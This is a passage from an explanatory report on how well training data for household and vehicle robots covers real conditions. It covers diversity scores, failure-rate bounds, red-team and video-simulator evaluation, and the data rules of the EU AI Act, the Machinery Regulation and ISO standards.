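In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tested whether pairs of factor values missing from the training data predict errors. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Their four factors were the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and its region on a map of image similarity that another network had learned. On images rotated by 45°, the network recognised 49% of those whose pairs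 all occurred in training and 18% of those with at least one missing pair.

Missing pairs helped to identify the harder images, but the overall percentage of missing pairs was a poor guide to accuracy. The training data lacked between 5% and 10% of the pairs at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% at 15° to 17% at 90°. The network recognised 99% of upright digits, but at 45° it lost half that accuracy even on images with no missing pair. When the researchers left out the similarity map, the only factor that depended on rotation, coverage did not correlate with error.

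A household checklist also misses gaps in any factor it leaves out. For the bottle-grasping robot in *SEVO*, a checklist of only the factors the researchers deliberately varied would have shown no gap, yet the robot failed on a white floor.

### Diversity scores and the similarity they depend on

Other methods measure how much the recordings differ without requiring a list of factors. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use for the effective number of species in a population. The user first chooses a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical recordings and 0 for two that have nothing in common. For *n* recordings, the results fill a square table *K* with *n* rows. If *λ*₁, …, *λ*ₙ are the eigenvalues of *K*/*n*, which describe how the variation in the table is spread over independent directions, then

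Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ).

The score is 1 if all the recordings are identical and equals the number of recordings if they are all completely different. Copying every recording ten times does not change the score.

Suppose a dataset has four recordings, with a kitchen and a bedroom each recorded once in bright light and once in dim light. Two recordings get half a point of similarity for sharing a room and half for sharing the lighting. The eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and the score is 2.83. If the team replaces the two dim recordings with copies of the two bright ones, the score falls to 1.75.

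If the similarity function compares only the rooms, removing all the dim recordings leaves the dataset's diversity score unchanged at 2.

In *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026) recorded a robot opening a drawer under five kinds of lighting, which their diversity measure did not distinguish. It compared recordings using general image features or the positions of objects, which may not capture a scene's overall brightness. A policy with a different image encoder could still be sensitive to that brightness. Zhao and colleagues advise calculating the Vendi score with several sets of features suited to the kind of diversity the dataset is meant to have.

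The score can also be insensitive to rare conditions that the features do capture. If 990 recordings are bright, 10 are dim and the two groups have nothing in common, the score is only 1.06, close to the 1.00 for a dataset with no dim recordings. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions that give rare items more weight, controlled by a setting called the order. At an order of 0.1, the same dataset scores 1.72.

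### Whether diversity scores predict a robot's success

Of the datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, 48.5% relied on a trained model's performance for evaluation. They object that a model can perform well by learning shortcuts, so good performance is weak evidence that the data is diverse. Two robot studies from 2026 instead scored the data before training a policy.

Sirigiri and colleagues found a strong association between diversity and success on simulated tasks, with correlations from 0.74 to 1.00. But their subsets differed in size, and larger subsets tend to have both higher diversity and higher success rates. In a fairer comparison, between subsets of equal size, demonstrations chosen for diversity gave better results than randomly chosen ones on an easy task, moving a can. On a harder task with two arms, they were no better or slightly worse when there were few demonstrations.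 The researchers suspect that a small, diverse set has too few similar examples of each movement for the policy to learn it reliably.

*DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on four tasks, keeping each dataset at 3,000 simulated demonstrations. The paper's own method rewards a simulated robot for finding different successful ways to do a task. Its datasets had the highest Vendi scores on average, and policies trained on them succeeded in 78% of real-world trials, compared with 39% for the next best method. Success was more closely associated with the score for a whole dataset than with the score for demonstrations from one fixed starting scene.

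Seven datasets per task are too few to measure that association precisely, and the methods also differed in how direct their movements were. As Park and colleagues strengthened the reward for diversity, the demonstrations kept getting more varied, but the trained policies did best at an intermediate setting. Their score compares only the motion of the gripper and the objects, so it does not measure variation in lighting or floors.

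### Testing the policy in each condition

Neither a count of gaps nor a diversity score gives a failure rate. For that, somebody has to run the policy in each condition, as *The Colosseum* and *LIBERO-Plus* do in simulation. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, known as the 95% upper bound:

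*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 60 trials without a failure, the bound is about 5%. For 20 trials, a common number in robot papers, it is about 14%.

Showing a bound of 5% on the failure rate in each of the 108 household conditions would therefore take 108 × 60 = 6,480 trials with no failures, or 540 hours at five minutes each. Even a good robot would probably not achieve this. If its true failure rate were 1% in every condition, it would fail at least once in about 49 of the 108. A single failure in 60 trials raises the bound for that condition to 7.7%. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, which repeated trials in one home are not.

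If all 6,480 trials succeeded, pooling them would give a bound of about 0.05% on the average failure rate. But that average applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, and the bound for each individual condition would still be 5%.

Testing only the 12 scenes in the earlier table would reduce the test to 720 trials and still include every pair at least 60 times. However, the test would combine a dim lamp and pale tiles only in a kitchen with some clutter. A perfect result there wouldn't show how the robot would perform on the same tiles in a crowded living room.

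To estimate the remaining risk, a developer can weight the bounds by share of use, as with the error rates in clear air and fog, and include untested conditions in the sum. If the tested conditions make up 97% of use and each has a bound of 5%, and the robot might always fail in the other 3%, the total is

0.97 × 5% + 0.03 × 100% = 7.85%.

This estimate is cautious, since the true rates are unlikely to be at their upper bounds in every condition. In this estimate, the 3% of use that is untested adds more than half as much risk as all the tested conditions together. Making the robot recognise the untested conditions and stop could reduce the total risk with less work than running thousands of extra trials in the other conditions.

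Inspectors can use the same bound to check the original list. If they visit 60 randomly chosen homes and find no unlisted conditions, probably no more than about 5% of such homes contain an unlisted condition.

### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) estimates a robot's success rate in new conditions without running it there. An image editor first changes photographs of familiar scenes to match a written request, such as blue lighting or a person near the table. The network in the robot's control policy turns each edited photograph into a list of numbers, and software measures how far that list is from those of the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the software flags the photograph as unfamiliar. The predicted success rate is the share of photographs without a flag.

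The researchers set the threshold so that the share of photographs flagged in familiar conditions roughly matches the robot's failure rate in those conditions. If the robot succeeds in 65% of familiar trials, the threshold flags about 35% of familiar photographs.

More than 500 trials of two grasping policies tested the predictions under 12 changes to lighting, background, distractors and table height. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the changes, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second. Some of the error comes from the real tests, because a success rate measured over about 20 trials can itself be off by 20 points.

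The method correctly predicted that changing the table height would reduce the robot's success rate far more than having a person stand nearby. In real trials, the success rate fell from about 65% to 10% when the table height changed, but stayed nearly the same when a person was present.

With errors of 10 to 19 points, the predictions cannot show that a robot fails less than 5% of the time, but their ranking of conditions can guide data collection. The team recorded about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions ranked worst: blue light, a blue table background and a changed table height. After further training, success rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions and two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background. The team did not train a policy on 300 new demonstrations from other conditions for comparison, so it is unclear how much choosing the worst conditions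 helped.

The predictions are likely to be less reliable for lighting changes that move shadows. The editor changed the colour of the light but left the shadows where they were, and moved shadows caused many of the failures that Fei and colleagues examined. The method also uses only the first image of each attempt and can't detect changes that don't appear in a photograph, such as a heavier object.

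### Testing robots in generated video

A learned video simulator can simulate a robot's whole attempt at a task. Given an image of the scene and the robot's next movements, it generates the images the cameras would probably record. The policy responds with further movements, and the cycle repeats. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared the Veo simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a policy in familiar scenes. The team then used an image editor to add coloured cloths, small and large toys, or unfamiliar objects for the robot to handle, and recreated the edited scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that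 new toys in the background would affect performance least, a new cloth more, and a new object to handle most.

The predicted and real success rates in those changed scenes had a correlation of 0.86. This is only moderate evidence because there were so few kinds of change, and none involved lighting. The simulated success rates were also lower than the real ones. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

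Papers on later simulators report closer agreement with real-robot tests. *RoboWorld* (2026) tested eight policies in simulation and found a correlation of 0.989 between those results and the policies' results on RoboArena, a leaderboard of tests on real robots. The comparison took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies over 90 sessions each. But that simulator received each policy's full sequence of actions in advance, so the result doesn't show whether a policy would react to generated images as it does to real ones.

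A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted success rates are right. If three robots succeed in 90%, 60% and 30% of real trials and a simulator predicts half of each rate, the correlation is still 1. The direction of the error also varies between simulators, so a developer can't apply one standard correction to all of them. The Veo simulator underestimated success, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. Both simulators tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks too easy.

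The agreement between simulated and real results may not hold for new policies or conditions. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits errors in the generated video. A video simulator also learns from recordings, so it can have the same gaps as the robot's training data. If neither has trained on dim kitchens, the simulator may generate an unrealistic kitchen in which the robot does well.

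Current simulators are accurate enough to help decide where to run real trials. A developer could simulate all 108 household conditions and then run 60 real trials in each of the 12 with the worst simulated results. Running another 60 in each of 10 conditions chosen at random from the rest would show whether the simulator had missed serious problems. This would take 1,320 real trials, about a fifth of the full programme, but would leave the other 86 conditions with only simulated results.

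## Legal and technical standards for representative data

A developer can measure how well a dataset covers the conditions of use, but cannot tell from that measurement alone how much coverage is enough before a robot goes on sale. The European Union's main rule on this is Article 10 of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which sets data requirements for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. An amendment in July 2026 delayed those requirements, and they will now apply to many robots only through a separate law on machinery.

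### What Article 10 asks of a dataset

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data developers use to set a model's parameters (training data), to tune the model and choose between versions (validation data), and to measure the finished system (test data). The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires all this data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether data meets these requirements depends on the system's intended purpose, which the company selling it defines.

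The Act also requires datasets to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, but does not define these words. For a home robot, geography might include how dark northern European homes get in winter, and context might include pale floors and crowded tables. Behaviour could cover residents who use a wheelchair or leave the lights off, and function could distinguish folding towels from carrying hot drinks.

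A company may combine several datasets to meet these requirements, so it could add recordings of dim rooms to a collection made in bright ones. That helps only if the same tasks appear in both, because otherwise the robot could learn the kind of shortcut found in pooled robot datasets. Article 10 does not specify how tasks and conditions should be paired.

The company must also know where its recordings came from and how people labelled them, and assess whether it has enough of them. It must look for biases that could affect health and safety, and for gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to deal with both.

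To check whether a robot overlooks wheelchair users, a company may need recordings labelled by disability, which EU law treats as health data. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets companies use such data to look for bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, if not before.

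### Which robots and vehicles it reaches

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system in a product is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The amendment kept both conditions but clarified that AI used only for convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Even a towel-folding policy could therefore count as a safety component if it controls a robot heavy enough to knock somebody over.

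| AI system | How Article 10 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI in a toy or medical robot | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a robot that counts as machinery | Through new requirements in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in a car or robotaxi | Only through future vehicle-approval rules, which must take it into account | No set date |
| Emotion recognition in a home robot | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

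The deadlines that apply directly are 12 to 16 months later than the original ones, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late.

Even after those dates, a company can keep selling a model that was already on the market, as long as its design does not change significantly. If retraining a robot on new recordings counts as a significant change, a company might put off adding recordings of dim rooms to its training data to keep its exemption.

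A home robot may also fall outside the machinery rules. The European Union's consolidated 2026 text of the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment, but it does not define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner probably qualifies, while a humanoid robot that makes beds is harder to classify.

If the humanoid does count as an appliance, its Wi-Fi connection brings it under the radio-equipment law, where Article 10 can still apply directly. But it would do so only if the robot needed an outside assessment for health or safety reasons, and checks required only because of radio interference no longer count. The Commission expects many smart home appliances to fall outside the high-risk class. The maker of a robot for private homes, where conditions vary widely, could therefore have no specific legal duty to use representative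 data, although general product-safety law would still apply.

### Self-learning safety functions from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It requires a notified body to assess machine-learning systems before sale if they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes close. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products.

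The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be correctable at any time. While it learns, it may not change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. It must also record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data and testing behind it. This requirement is much weaker than Article 10, because a manufacturer could accurately describe a dataset that includes no dim rooms.

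It is also unclear which systems count as self-evolving. Most robot policies are trained before sale and then stay fixed. The explanatory recitals in the original text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) exclude software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions, which could exempt a fixed neural network. But the recitals also give "data dependency" and "opacity" among the reasons for outside assessment, and a fixed network has both. Stopping a detector from learning does not make it safer if its training data never included a person lying on the floor.

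IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations cited this uncertainty when they asked for a delay of at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment was crucial for machines whose safety depends on AI. The associations dropped the request in early 2026 without giving reasons. Official guidance was still not finished that April, according to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

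From January 2027 until the new data requirements arrive, possibly as late as August 2028, manufacturers may choose to follow standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that standards cannot replace protections missing from the law. They imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker, leaving no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem, since a self-evolving brake would have to keep a record. But the record is only for proving conformity to a national authority that requests it, so the driver might never see it.

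### Describing conditions and hazards

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Article 10 does not require one, but a manufacturer could use one to show compliance. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can supply parts of it. These standards are voluntary, but in the EU a product that follows a standard the Commission has formally cited is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers.

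ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers of automated vehicles a common way to specify an operational design domain. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain, airborne particles and light) and moving elements (such as traffic). A developer can then include or exclude particular values, for example by ruling out fog with visibility below 100 m. Developers can check their data against the resulting list, but the standard does not set how many recordings each condition needs. A home-robot company would have to write its own categories, and a measurable limit such as "below 50 lux" would be easier to check than "dim".

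ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun, and the standard would treat the low sun as a triggering condition. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce known hazards by changing the system's design or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones with varied tests. The standard addresses problems like the alleged failures in glare and fog that led to the Tesla investigation, and the decision to keep driving into detected floodwater that led to the Waymo recall.

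ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, covers data in the most detail. It treats a dataset as an engineered part with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Developers following it trace how a missing condition or wrong label could lead to harm. This is similar to what Article 10 requires, but ISO/PAS 8800 was written for road vehicles, which Article 10 does not cover directly.

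The main safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482. Its first edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that help people walk. It addresses hazards from wrong autonomous decisions but predates today's learned policies and gives no test for representative data. A revision extending it to service robots in general had reached the draft stage by 2025, so a manufacturer should check which edition is current before relying on it. Following the standard may not be enough to meet the AI requirements. The Commission has been reviewing about 670 older machinery standards for use under the new Regulation, and plans to restrict their legal effect where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety.

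### From data requirements to evidence

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York set out a method for building a safety case in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), known as AMLAS. The method starts with what the whole system must do to be safe, then derives requirements for the learned part and, from those, requirements for the data. Later stages cover training, verification and deployment.

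Suppose a company sells a robot that brings hot drinks to older people in their flats. The robot must stop before it touches anyone. The company decides that its learned person detector must therefore succeed in at least 99.8% of approaches, in any light from 20 to 1,000 lux. AMLAS groups the resulting data requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the images come from the robot's own cameras, at its own height, in homes like those of its customers.
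- **Completeness:** they show people standing, sitting, using wheelchairs and lying on the floor, across the whole range of light.
- **Balance:** each of these groups has enough examples to learn from and to test.
- **Accuracy:** the labels mark the whole person, including anyone partly hidden by furniture.

The company records why each requirement follows from the need to stop in time, logs how it collected the images, and checks them against the requirements. If the images show nobody lying on the floor in dim light, the company could record more examples, fit a lamp or depth camera, or stop the robot from carrying drinks in the dark. Writing down its decision would also help to show that it had dealt with a data gap, as Article 10 requires. Under AMLAS, the development team does not have access to the verification data. For this robot, that data should come from different homes, because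 new pictures of a kitchen already in the training data would make the test too easy.

Article 10 does not settle whether "sufficiently representative" should be judged by the proportions of conditions in the data or by the detector's error rates in those conditions. Suppose the robot will spend 10% of its working hours below 50 lux, but only 2% of the training images are that dark. The proportion of dim images is a fifth of the proportion in use. But if the detector misses people equally rarely in bright and dim light, the company could fairly argue that 2% is enough. A dataset with exactly 10% dim images could match the lighting in the homes and still produce a detector that misses too many people after sunset.

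Results in each condition are the better evidence, since the aim is to prevent harm, but they require many trials. By the usual statistical bound, supporting a 99.8% success rate takes about 1,500 approaches without a miss. Testing four postures in two levels of light would therefore take about 12,000 approaches. Neither Article 10 nor AMLAS sets a required success rate, so someone also has to decide whether 99.8% is good enough for a robot carrying hot tea.

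Under AMLAS, the company must explain why its data is representative, and an assessor can challenge that explanation. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that their system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Letting a reviewer choose extra test conditions would partly correct for this.

A company could also narrow its data requirements by declaring that the robot is for well-lit rooms only, because Article 10 ties those requirements to the intended purpose. The Machinery Regulation, where it applies, makes this harder by requiring manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as using the robot in a dim room in the evening.

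### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, none of which requires representative training data. The regulator intervenes when it suspects a defect, as it did with Tesla and Waymo. The American and European systems partly overlap. California requires permits before driverless cars can carry the public, many European manufacturers assess their own products, and EU authorities can order recalls.

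Checking before sale protects people who never agreed to take part in a test, such as pedestrians and visiting grandchildren. It also creates records that are available when something goes wrong. More than two and a half years after the fatal crash, the US regulator asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust its detection software had learned from. A rule like Article 10 would require the company to examine any gaps in that training data before selling the car.

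The case for acting after products are in use, rather than before sale, is that nobody can list every condition in advance. Real use exposes hazards that a checklist missed, and a company that controls its fleet can respond fast, as Waymo did when it restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio flood. Rules before sale also need standards and thresholds that Europe has struggled to produce, so Article 10 will not apply directly to AI in products such as toys and medical robots until August 2028, four years after the AI Act took effect. Paperwork is hardest on small companies, which make up about 98% of the machinery sector, and delay harms people who need a robot's help.

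Recalls work only if someone notices the failures. A crash on a public road usually has witnesses and often a police report, but there may be neither when a robot scalds its owner in a private kitchen. When the Commission studied machinery accidents in 2026, it tried to include those outside the workplace but could not, because the European injury database was incompatible with its other data. Until records of such accidents improve, waiting for accidents to reveal gaps in training data is a weaker safeguard for home robots than for cars.
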